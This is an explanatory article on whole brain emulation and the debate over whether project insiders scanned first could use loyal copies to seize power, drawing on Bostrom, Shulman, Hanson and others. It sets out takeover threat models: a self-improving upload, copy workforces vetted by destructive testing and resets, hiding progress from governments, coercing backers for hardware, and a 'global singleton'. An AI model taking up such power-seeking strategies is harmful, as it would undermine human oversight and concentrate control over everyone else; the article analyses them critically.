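# Project insiders uploading themselves first as a path to seizing control

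## What brain emulation is and who inside a project could be scanned first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. A project would scan the brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect and behave, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it thinks and acts as that person would. The result is also called an "upload" or "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human or any other animal.

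The first project to succeed will have to choose whose brain to scan, and its engineers, its executives and the officials who supervise it are best placed to influence that choice. If these insiders were scanned first, they might gain a large, fast and like-minded workforce before anyone outside had one, and use it to take power. No working project exists to observe, so everything written about the danger rests on argument, modelling or comparison with other fields.

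### What an emulation requires

Emulation is a stricter term than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

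Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises, divides brain emulation into scanning, translation and computing.

Scanning means recording the brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, down to single synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. The established method is electron microscopy of very thin slices, which shows shapes but little chemistry. The chemistry matters because two synapses that look alike can carry different receptor proteins and behave differently. Expansion microscopy captures some of the chemistry. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and they stain selected proteins.

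Translation, which turns the scan into a model that runs, is less advanced. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) compares the missing step to a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. This compiler would take an image of brain tissue with its molecules labelled and return the electrical properties that a simulator needs. Training it would require data that do not exist, because researchers would have to measure how living tissue responds to stimulation and then image the same tissue, across hundreds of classes of cell and synapse.

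Learning is harder still to emulate. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that most models so far freeze the strength of every synapse. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be useless as a worker, let alone as a conspirator. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might gradually become unlike the original person, much as long-term drug use changes people.

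Hardware is the best-understood requirement. The survey's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimates that emulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second and one to three petabytes of memory, and that memory and the links between chips are the tightest constraints. By the LessWrong memo's figures, meeting those requirements for one person would take ten thousand or more Nvidia H100 chips.

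### What software allows that a body does not

The economist Robin Hanson set out the consequences early, in an essay in the magazine *Extropy* (1994). Operators could read out the state of one emulation and write it into a second machine while the first kept running. The two minds would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. The new copy would need no childhood or training, so a copy of a contract lawyer could start work as a contract lawyer immediately. On fast enough hardware, an emulation could also think many times faster than the biological original, and might do months of work in a week.

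A saved snapshot of the emulation would let operators restart the same person from the same moment as often as they liked. Hanson saw these snapshots mainly as backups against death, but the same file could also supply recruits who were all copies of one person. Whoever ran the computers could also pause or delete any copy.

### Where the science stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. They found no case of anyone recording more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

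The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. The most advanced model of it, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movement but cannot learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the worm simulation as a model of one behavioural regime, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

Most of the recent progress concerns the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a connectome of the adult fly's brain into a running model of more than 127,000 very simple neurons. Of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, the model got 91% right. The newest work, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), adds the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Its network has 172,433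 neurons, keeps the published brain model's parameters without tuning them, and runs in a simulated body. The virtual fly walked around obstacles to 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number per neuron the same, the figure fell to 18%, which shows that the measured wiring carries information about behaviour.

It also leaves a lot out. The team tested 15 neural pathways whose function biologists already know, and only seven met the criteria set in advance. A smell activated 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. Hardware limits don't explain these results, since *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one reprogrammable chip. The tests also concern things that flies in general do, while the kind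 of emulation that matters for insiders would have to preserve one individual.

No one yet has a complete map of a mammal's brain to run as an emulation. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest human sample at that resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a full mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years.

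Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, has claimed much more. In March 2026 it released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reported the company's claim that the simulation matched the firing of real neurons with 95% accuracy.

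The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how Eon's video worked. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body. When the body touched sugar or gathered dust, the software switched on the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read a few hand-picked output neurons and translated their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already able to produce walking and grooming then moved the body. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed) could have replaced the brain model and produced much the same video. Eon conceded in its own blog post that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily".

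In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk. It succeeded, which shows that a simulated fly can walk without a copy of a fly's brain. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly was not a full copy. (Shiu is also an author of the 2025 survey, which discloses his stake in Eon.) Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. When a new fly connectome set off another round of viral demonstrations in September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) repeated in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly.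 For an outsider, a project's announcements are weak evidence of how close it is to success.

AI systems are far ahead of emulation. Language models already do useful work, such as helping to draft the 2025 survey of the emulation field, and no emulation has done any. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a 50% chance of one by 2064. The LessWrong memo predicts that AI of general human ability will arrive well before then, and that a human emulation would follow six months later at the earliest, and more likely after more than a year. Hanson's scenario assumed AI would prove so hard that emulation would arrive first. If AI arrives first, insiders who want a tireless digital workforce will already have one, so copying themselves will add less to their power.

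### Engineers, executives and officials

Engineers control the scanner, the model and access to the computers that run it. They can start or alter a copy, and they may be the only people able to tell whether a file labelled with one person's name really holds that person. They have no authority to decide who is scanned next.

Executives have the authority to set the order of scanning, the budget and the hiring, so they can fill a laboratory with people loyal to them. But they depend on staff for all the technical work, and those staff could refuse to do it or reveal the plan.

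Government officials could also be insiders, because a human project would probably be too large for one company. The survey's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), estimates the cost at $10 billion or more and describes a possible coalition of governments, philanthropy and industry on the scale of CERN. A government involved in the project could authorise or forbid the scan, classify the programme, and supply the computers. The power to classify is the most concerning of these because secrecy can exclude outsiders who might otherwise object.

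### Why insiders might go first without any plot

Project staff are convenient to scan first because they are on site, and their consent is easier to defend because they understand the risks better than any outside volunteer could. The first emulation will also be full of faults, and an emulated person who helped build the model can describe what has gone wrong and help fix it. Specialists are so scarce that copying one may be the quickest way to relieve the project's labour shortage.

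Some proposals explicitly call for uploading skilled insiders. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart, Sandberg and the researcher known as davidad discuss a plan to upload scientists who work on AI safety, so that they can think faster than AI progresses. People who join an emulation project may also want to be emulated themselves. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in the field, told the McGovern Institute that audiences in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions the idea, while those in Boston give him suspicious looks.

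However, the scan would probably kill them. Laboratories map a brain's wiring after death by fixing the brain with chemicals, cutting it up and imaging the pieces. The LessWrong memo argues that better instruments will not change this soon. The scanner has to resolve details of about 15 nanometres throughout a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres, and the best methods for living brains are either thousands of times too coarse or reach only a millimetre deep. If the team discovered after a failed scan that it should have stained for one more protein, it could not try again, because the brain would already have been destroyed.

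Hanson expected that some people would accept the loss of their original brain. They would be people who are close to death, who are convinced that the copy would really be them, or who rank some cause above their own survival. Healthy and cautious staff would mostly wait. The project would then be running many copies of its least cautious members, who are perhaps the least suitable people to copy.

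The same fact makes a bid for power less attractive to an executive or official. They would have to give up a living body and a position they already held, and trust colleagues to start the copy and obey it. Even someone acting only for themselves would need accomplices who stay behind, because nobody can slice their own brain. A harmless scanner would weaken this deterrent, as would a method that worked on brains preserved after natural death. Such a method would also give the project candidates from outside its staff.

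### Three ways it could happen

In an open decision, the project's board or its supervising agency chooses to scan staff first, for reasons like those above, and announces the choice, so critics can object beforehand. The danger comes afterward, because even a lawful choice gives a small group control of the first copies.

A leader's abuse of authority may look identical to legitimate use from outside. An executive or official who controls the order of scanning could put themselves or their loyalists first and cite safety or national security as the reason. Staff could see the scans taking place, but might not know their purpose or might not dare to refuse.

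In a secret scan, a few people without authority would scan a brain and hide both the scan and the copy. The physical work is a serious obstacle. The LessWrong memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, that a faster scan would need proportionally more of both, and that chemical preparation alone takes several weeks. A hidden second laboratory therefore seems unlikely, and the plotters would also have to explain why a colleague was missing. Passing off one brain as another in an authorised scan might work better. Once any insider has been scanned, though, the plotters would not need microscopes. A handful of engineers with the right access could copy the extracted wiring data, which would come to a few petabytes, and run it somewhere else.

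## The case that the first people copied could take control

### One mind that improves itself

An early version of the danger involves a single emulated person and no conspiracy. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI. An emulation would be much easier to improve than a brain, because its operators could run it faster, give it more computing power or streamline its design. Past some point the emulation might improve itself, with each version better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one emulation could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the human level. It might then invent technologies that nobody could match and use them to stop anyone else from uploading. Bostrom called this a takeover by a "transcending upload".

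Bostrom classed the takeover as an existential risk, although it need not kill anyone. His definition covers any outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and the takeover meets the second condition. He sorted existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops much further. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value. The takeover is a "shriek", in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, in this case because one selfish mind's preferences have shaped all of it.

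In Bostrom's classification of risks, permanence matters more than cruelty. He counts a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. Human dictators die, but an emulated ruler might be much harder to outlast because loyal operators could keep restarting the emulation from a saved state.

Bostrom did not discuss how a project would choose the person to upload, but in the same paper he described how insiders could take power through AI. In that scenario, a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could select its goals and form a world government based on the group's own values. He gave no numerical probability for either scenario, though he thought shriek scenarios had "substantial probability".

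Roger Dearnaley's later essay *3. Uploading* states the same worry more bluntly. Dearnaley argues that an emulation of a person would have human desires but might not care about other people's, so whoever uploaded early and improved fastest could end up running everything. Other emulations would be in danger too, because someone who had raised their IQ to 1,000 would be helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who had reached 10,000. The numbers are only illustrations, since IQ has no meaning at that level. Dearnaley doesn't expect virtual palaces to satisfy such a ruler, because dictators want to impose their will on other people and rarely feel safe enough to retire.

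Both versions depend on somebody discovering how to make a human mind much smarter, but a project could succeed at emulation without knowing how to do that. A faithful enough copy of a brain's wiring might work even if nobody, including the emulated person, understood why. Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, made an argument that requires only that a project can copy capable people and run them cheaply.

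### A workforce in place of a genius

Shulman made the argument in November 2008, in comments on Robin Hanson's blog post *Emulations Go Foom*. Hanson (2008) had predicted that the leading project would be at most about a year ahead of its rivals. He could not see how any project would get far enough ahead to take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. Shulman accepted this condition and argued that copying would meet it, because copies of one person could form a cartel with an "utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

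Suppose the first project scans able people who share an ideology and already know how emulation works. Before the scans, it could recruit only from the few thousand experts in the field. Afterwards, it can run millions of copies, all of which start out with the aims of the people scanned. A human organisation of that size would contain factions, informers and people who had joined for the salary. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American guest essay on Hanson's later work, points out that one scan might be enough to supply all the copies.

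The millions of copies would be most useful to the project as researchers. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, considered what happens once an emulation costs less to run than a skilled person earns. From then on, copying an engineer the project already employs would be cheaper than hiring another. A copy could study an unfamiliar subject at high speed and then be copied any number of times, so the project would pay for the training only once. Each gain in efficiency would let the same hardware run more copies, who could look for further gains. Shulman also wrote this feedback loop as an equation. Hardware would replace skilled people as the main limit on progress.

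Shulman argued that the loop would start quickly because a few thousand human staff of mixed ability would have been making emulations cheaper right up to that point. A workforce thousands of times larger, made up entirely of copies of the best staff, should therefore make large gains even if the easiest ones were gone. This argument rests on plausibility, since nobody has seen a research team grow a thousandfold in a few weeks. Copies of one engineer might also all get stuck at the same place.

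Hanson had assumed that a successful project would soon start selling emulations. Shulman thought the project would do better to wait, even if its only goal was profit. Intellectual property rights are insecure, so selling emulations would probably give away the method and create competition in markets the project could have monopolised. Hanson answered that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman replied that other investors would have to hire humans, while the project could get far more research for the same money by renting computers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined the exchange, compared the project to a buyer who pays wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail.

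Fear might motivate a project's leaders more than profit. Shulman expected the release of emulations to push wages below what a human needs to live on, upset the military balance and leave humans outnumbered. Democracies would have to deny emulations the vote or hand power to them. A chief executive who foresaw this would have little reason to sell emulations, because the economic system that gave the profits value might not last. Publishing the method would be no safer, since another state or company could then use it to take over.

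The argument applies to well-meaning insiders as well as to would-be tyrants. Hanson said that an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project, and Shulman replied that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run it in the same way. They could justify it to themselves as a way to disarm the world's dictatorships, or to prevent a race in which everyone would waste the resources of space on expanding faster than their rivals. People who believe that somebody is bound to take control have a reason to do it first, and that reason seems stronger to them the more highly they think of their own values.

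Their good intentions might not last. Shulman asked what the top ten thousand members of North Korea's ruling party would do if they could share all future resources with humanity or keep them. He would not be surprised if they kept them, and he thought a group that began with noble aims could drift to the same position. Rulers today have selfish reasons to treat people tolerably, because they can trade with them and tax them. Those reasons would weaken once human labour was worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Even so, Shulman expected most victorious groups to begin by disarming everyone else, and to kill only as much as needed to stop rivals from developing the same technology. He recommended none of this and wanted treaties backed by inspection, so that nobody would have to trust the leading developer's motives.

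### The state's version and the firm's

In the more detailed of Shulman's two scenarios, a country with a large share of the world's computers develops emulation in a programme like the Manhattan Project. Its leaders understand what copies could do, so they allow the project to scan only people who are intelligent, expert and loyal. Testers can then check the copies' loyalty by running trials that destroy copies, examining the emulated brains directly, and seeing how any new skill or modification affects a copy's motives before adopting it. The project also regularly resets copies to an earlier saved state, which limits value drift.

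Next, the government turns its server farms over to the copies. Some take control of military robots and automated vehicles, and others watch the population, after which no domestic rebellion could succeed. Foreign powers could still attack, but only at the risk of nuclear war, as now. With the state protected in this way, the remaining copies do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. Once they have done the equivalent of billions of years of skilled work, they build new infrastructure within days and extend the state's control over the rest of the planet. Shulman called the result a "global singleton", a single authority that nobody in the world can challenge. It would have the values of the national project.

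The timetable is the least convincing part of the story. Faster thinking doesn't make concrete set or factories ship parts sooner, and Shulman explained the speed by assuming advanced manufacturing that the copies would have to invent. The first half of the story is more plausible, because a government could use the robots and cameras it already had to secure itself against its own citizens, then take years to do the rest.

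In Shulman's other scenario, a private firm reaches emulation first and its chief executive chooses close friends and family members to upload. The firm would test their friendship and shared values again after uploading them. Choosing them would make commercial sense, because copies who stuck together could act as a cartel and earn much higher profits than copies who competed. It would also protect the chief executive, who might not survive an uncontrolled release.

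Destructive scanning makes the family firm harder to imagine than the state project. The chief executive would need friends or relatives who had the right skills and were willing to die in the scan, and most people have few of them. Governments have long experience of finding people who will risk death for a cause, although near-certain death is much more to ask of them.

Hanson doubted that copies would be loyal enough for either scenario, and mentioned that twins fight. Shulman replied in a follow-up post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, by arguing from Hanson's own forecast. Hanson expected emulations to rent their hardware in a competitive market and to face eviction if they could not pay. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, on one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work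 more cheaply. The Alices learn that Google will shortly evict them, which for them means death. If they submit, then owners evidently can make large numbers of copies obey, and a group bent on conquest could do the same. If they resist, the human owners are likely to lose their property. So the peaceful future in which biological humans live off their investments requires the obedience that Hanson thought unlikely.

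This is a good reply to Hanson, but it gives less support to the idea that insiders could take over. The Alices might accept eviction because they respect the law, and refuse to help with a coup for the same reason. And if they revolted, the winners could be whichever emulations were most numerous by then, with no special role for the first people scanned.

### Getting the hardware and escaping the government

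A state project would find computers more easily, because its government could assign it a large part of the nation's server farms. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman estimated that these could immediately run many millions of copies at normal human speed. That estimate follows from his assumption that a copy already costs less than a skilled worker. At today's prices, it would be far too high, because a single emulation would need so many chips.

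A firm would have to earn or borrow the money for the same capacity, or get others to provide it. Shulman suggested that it could sell the copies' work but keep the copies themselves, so that customers would have no emulation to steal. Fast emulations might produce books, music and games, which an existing company would sell online without saying who had made them. The firm might also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with spare server time and win them over with promises, arguments or threats. It could offer lenders extremely high interest because no court would be able to make it pay if the plan succeeded.

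Advances in AI since 2008 have weakened this part of the argument. Language models now produce text and code cheaply, so the firm would be entering a crowded market. Shulman also imagined the firm proving its success to anonymous backers by producing complex original text the moment they asked for it. Any chatbot can now do that, so the demonstration would give backers no reason to be impressed.

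Shulman himself did not expect a firm to get that far. He wrote that governments would use national security laws to seize the technology as soon as they learned of it, and he called it absurd to think a firm could proceed undisturbed. In the comments, he doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would fail to nationalise the company. He thought a president would be more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles.

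Bostrom later reached a similar view. In *Superintelligence*, he predicted that intelligence agencies would start watching promising projects once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near, and that a government could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. He added that an emulation project would be easier to watch than AI research because it needs so much physical equipment. Carrigan (2023), who quotes the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds it politically naive, partly because it treats technology firms as separate from a national security apparatus to which they already belong.

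Bostrom is probably right that a laboratory with thousands of microscopes is hard to hide. But officials who know about the laboratory may still not know that an emulation has started working, since that happens inside a computer and only a few engineers need to see it. Shulman thought that organisations can often keep technical secrets for months, particularly when their members believe in the cause. In his account, the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism, while the Allies had more success keeping its secrets from the Nazis. A project that recruited people who shared its ideology would therefore have the staff least likely to leak.

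Nationalisation would not remove the danger either. It would stop a chief executive from taking power, but the officials who took over the project would have the same opportunity and far more hardware than the firm could have bought. Most of the engineers would keep their jobs, since nobody else could run the system. If Carrigan is right that the firms and the state are already entangled, nationalisation might change little except the chain of command.

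### The argument step by step

Shulman's summary has four points and ends once the project has its hardware. The full argument, including the steps from his comments, has ten premises. The label after each premise shows whether it concerns technology, concerns motive, or assumes that nobody intervenes in time.

1. A project produces an emulation that can learn and do skilled research, including research on emulation. (Technology)
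2. A copy costs less to run than a comparable expert costs to employ, and enough hardware exists for very large numbers of copies. (Technology)
3. The people who control the order of scanning choose able candidates who share their aims or are loyal to them. (Motive)
4. Testing and regular resets keep the copies' aims close to those of the people scanned. (Technology)
5. The insiders in charge set the copies to improving the technology, when they could have sold or published it. (Motive)
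6. The project obtains hardware on a large scale, and no supplier or authority cuts it off. (Nobody intervenes)
7. The copies make progress faster than any rival can catch up. (Technology)
8. Staff, courts, competitors and foreign governments fail to stop the project while they still can. (Nobody intervenes)
9. The copies can act in the physical world, by operating machines or by paying, persuading or coercing people. (Technology)
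10. The insiders, or the copies themselves, decide to rule. (Motive)

The argument has ten premises, so it could easily fail even if each one seems reasonable on its own. But multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would also be a mistake, because some premises make others more likely. A leader who picks loyalists for political reasons (premise 3) is more likely than most to keep the technology secret (premise 5) and to use it to rule (premise 10). If the copies improve the technology very fast, outsiders also have less time to notice and intervene.

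The premises about intervention also differ between the two scenarios. A firm has to avoid intervention by its own government. When the government runs the project, the authority that would normally step in is the one taking power, so premise 8 depends on whether its own courts, legislature and staff can resist, or whether foreign states will risk intervening.

Premise 7 has lost the most plausibility over time. The copies in Shulman's scenario would have been the only large digital workforce in the world, but it now seems likely that rivals would have AI researchers of their own by the time anyone scanned a human brain. The people who made the first copies might still have unusual reason to trust them, but the copies would no longer be unusually numerous or fast.

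Premise 10 leaves open who would end up in charge. A chief executive who stayed biological and copied trusted friends would come to depend entirely on the copies. Once the copies did the research and ran the machines, they would need nothing from the chief executive, who would stay in charge only through their affection. Insiders who foresaw this would have a reason to copy themselves too, even if the process destroyed their brains.

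### What copying changes for a would-be ruler

No ruler can collect taxes, guard prisons and put down revolts alone. These tasks require soldiers, police officers, clerks and technicians, any of whom may refuse an order, warn the intended victims or demand a reward. Most would-be dictators have to win over many such people before they can seize power, and then keep their generals content afterwards.

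With emulation, a ruler could find one suitable officer and make as many copies as necessary. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observed that copies of saved emulation states could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force with a single ideology, and that a government might even assign one copy to every resident. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest very tentatively that better coordination technology could make despots harder to overthrow and reduce their need to accommodate the elite or the public. AI systems that obeyed one leader would have much the same effect without anyone being uploaded.

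Copies of an officer would share the original's conscience. If the original would have refused to fire on a crowd, a million copies would probably refuse too, and the ruler would have no other kind of soldier to send. Shulman's exhaustive testing is meant to catch this in advance. Unlike the commander of an ordinary army, a ruler who could simulate giving the order would soon learn which candidates to reject.

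The insiders would still need human help at the beginning. Technicians have to prepare the brain and run the scanner, and other people keep the power stations and chip factories working. Until the copies have machines that can replace these workers, a strike or a leak could end the attempt. The insiders' dependence on other people therefore falls only gradually, and their colleagues have the most power to stop them before the first copy is useful.

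The first group could also take control without force if the law gave every copy a vote, because it could win elections by making more copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. Dearnaley proposes that each original person share a single vote with all their copies. This would protect elections, but the first group would keep what its copies had earned and any weapons they operated. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control armed forces made up of AIs, so that no single leader could order a coup.

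## The case that competitors, leaks and markets would prevent it

Shulman's argument requires a project that stays ahead long enough to use its copies. Robin Hanson, whose 2008 post started the debate, did not think any project would, because he expected close rivals, frequent leaks, and profits so large that nobody would keep emulations off the market. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the post and the replies from Shulman, Yudkowsky and the economist James Miller.

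### Why the lead might be short

Hanson expected investors to accept long odds because exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth trillions of dollars. He guessed that dozens of groups would try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their mistakes.

He could think of only a few distinct ways to emulate a brain, so some rivals would already have the equipment to copy the winner. If every project took a different approach, they would all have to re-equip first. News of a working emulation, even a very expensive one, would also bring these rivals enormous investment. He therefore did not expect the leader to get much more than a year ahead.

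The assumption that there would be many competitors is the weakest part of this argument. Uploading a human now looks expensive enough to need a coalition of governments and companies, and there might be only one or two such coalitions, rather than the dozens of start-ups Hanson imagined. In a post a few days earlier, Hanson had listed factors that help one competitor pull away from the rest, and noted that the leader's margin over the second best is smaller when there are more competitors. With two entrants, a lead of several years would not be surprising.

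Even if one project clearly won the race to emulate a brain, its first emulation would probably cost too much to be useful. The project would have to make it cheaper while checking that it stayed sane. Hanson expected large savings at first, then thousands of small ones that were harder to find. A team that was brilliant at the original breakthrough might be mediocre at cutting costs, or bad at dealing with suppliers and regulators. So the first project to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations, and yet another might be the first to sell them cheaply, which would bring in most of the revenue.

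Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart realised by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. But the comparison is weaker for emulation, because a project that can copy its own engineers could supply much of that community itself.

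In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that early adopters have gained less from each great economic transition than from the one before. Information now spreads more easily, and economies double in fewer generations, so the leaders have less time to outbreed everyone else. But emulations don't take twenty years to mature, so with enough hardware, one lineage could multiply many times before the economy doubled once. That would restore an advantage that early adopters had lost.

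*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book about a society of emulations, argues that how many groups take part in the transition depends on which technology is ready last. If it is computers, everyone sees the change coming and many groups take part. If it is scanning, people still see it coming, but few take part. If it is models of brain cells, few take part and the change is unexpected. This last case looks the most likely, because cell models are currently less advanced than scanning, and computers will probably be much cheaper by the time anyone has good models. Hanson had already conceded in 2008 that a group which made the last modelling breakthrough when computers were cheap could gain enormous wealth "to use as they saw fit".

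A lead based on cell models might also be the easiest to lose. The models are information, so one unhappy employee could leak them. A rival that already had a brain scan could then start work almost immediately, but any other would have to make a scan first.

### Who gets scanned when the aim is profit

Hanson thought a project seeking profit would scan people who stay sane as software and can earn high wages. Such people are unlikely to be fanatically loyal to whoever runs the project, and he doubted that their copies would cooperate well enough to hold a cartel together. Shulman called the profit motive "a big if" because he expected a government to take over any firm that got this far.

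*The Age of Em* describes the market version in more detail. The first people scanned are at the peak of their careers, and younger people, who can learn more, come later. By the time copies of about a thousand people are competing for jobs, almost all wages have fallen to within roughly four times the cost of the hardware. Most of the money goes to the thousand most productive "clans", Hanson's word for all the copies of one person. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains that employers have no reason to copy anyone but the best workers in each field, so trillions of emulations could be copies of a few exceptional people.

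Hanson doesn't think this concentration would let anyone rule. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that probably no single clan, firm or nation would hold more than a third of the total for its type, and that a few large groups can still compete hard. The one-third figure is a guess, and Hanson compared clans to brands, one of which had 75% of its market in the data he cited on food and sporting goods. But size alone would not give a clan political control, since its members would work for many employers.

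The market could still favour insiders. Hanson says the first people scanned would gain an advantage from being first, and a senior emulation engineer fits his description of them well. Such an engineer is well paid, at the peak of a career, and able to help with the project's most urgent task, making emulations cheaper. A board that cared only about profit might choose the same people to scan first as a conspirator would.

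Profit and obedience may also be harder to separate than Hanson assumed. In a review of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy "humble workaholics" who were content to serve. Caplan (2016) added in a follow-up post that humans would at first control which brains to copy, and would choose docile ones. Employers could run a few dozen copies under threat of death to see what they could do, then hold every other copy to that standard. Caplan took some comfort from this because docile copies would be unlikely to rebel, but a would-be dictator needs docile copies too. Hanson told a reader of the review that owning emulations would not guarantee control of them, since stockholders have little control over public companies. But executives do control those companies, so the comparison is not very reassuring about project insiders.

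### What it costs a project to keep its copies

The most technical part of the debate was about whether a project with cheap emulations could do research for less than its rivals. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a copy costs $20,000 a year to run and could earn $100,000 a year if the project rented it out. In Yudkowsky's view, the project gets a researcher for $20,000 while its rivals pay $100,000 for a human, and this advantage compounds.

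Hanson replied that the researcher really costs the project $100,000, the revenue it gives up by not renting out the copy (the opportunity cost). By this accounting, the leader is richer than its rivals but gets no more research for each dollar. Hanson added that if firms gained a big advantage by supplying themselves at cost, they would all join large cooperatives and buy from one another at cost. In fact, conglomerates tend to suffer from inflexible internal prices, and most would be more efficient if broken up.

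Hanson's accounting is correct for a firm that can rent out as many copies as it likes at the going wage, but a project that had just succeeded could not do this. Hanson expected regulators to take months or years to approve emulations, and customers to take as long to reorganise their work around them. Until then the project would have little revenue to give up, and a researcher would cost it not much more than $20,000. Even once the market opened, the project would be the only seller, and renting out a million extra copies would push down the wage. The last few hundred thousand would bring in very little, so the project would lose little revenue by keeping them for research.

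The $100,000 figure also doesn't account for Shulman's worry that sales would reveal the method. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies avoid this by selling a service and keeping their source code private. An emulation project that sold only its copies' work would earn revenue while keeping its monopoly, which weakens Hanson's argument that the desire for revenue would make the technology public.

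Shulman and Yudkowsky are therefore right that the sole owner of a cheap method would get more research for its money. It would lose that advantage once a second project had cheap emulations too, because both would then pay about the same for a researcher.

Miller questioned whether it would matter even before then. He imagined firm A, which has a cheap design, and firm B, which has an expensive one that needs a lot of time and capital to improve. A would make more money than B from each extra dollar, but if investors expected B to earn a profit in the long run, B could raise all the money it wanted. Miller's argument shows that B need not fail for lack of funds, but not that B will catch up, because B still needs the time, and money can shorten the work only so far when experts are scarce. Shulman answered that lenders must also believe courts will enforce their contracts. Investors who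 thought A was about to take over the country would have little reason to lend to B.

### Whether the leader would treat it as a war

Hanson's other objection was that Shulman, Yudkowsky and Miller all assumed everyone would behave as if they were in a total war, in which the other side can't be trusted and any cooperation is a mistake. He wrote a parody of this attitude and called it a "crazy paranoid rant".

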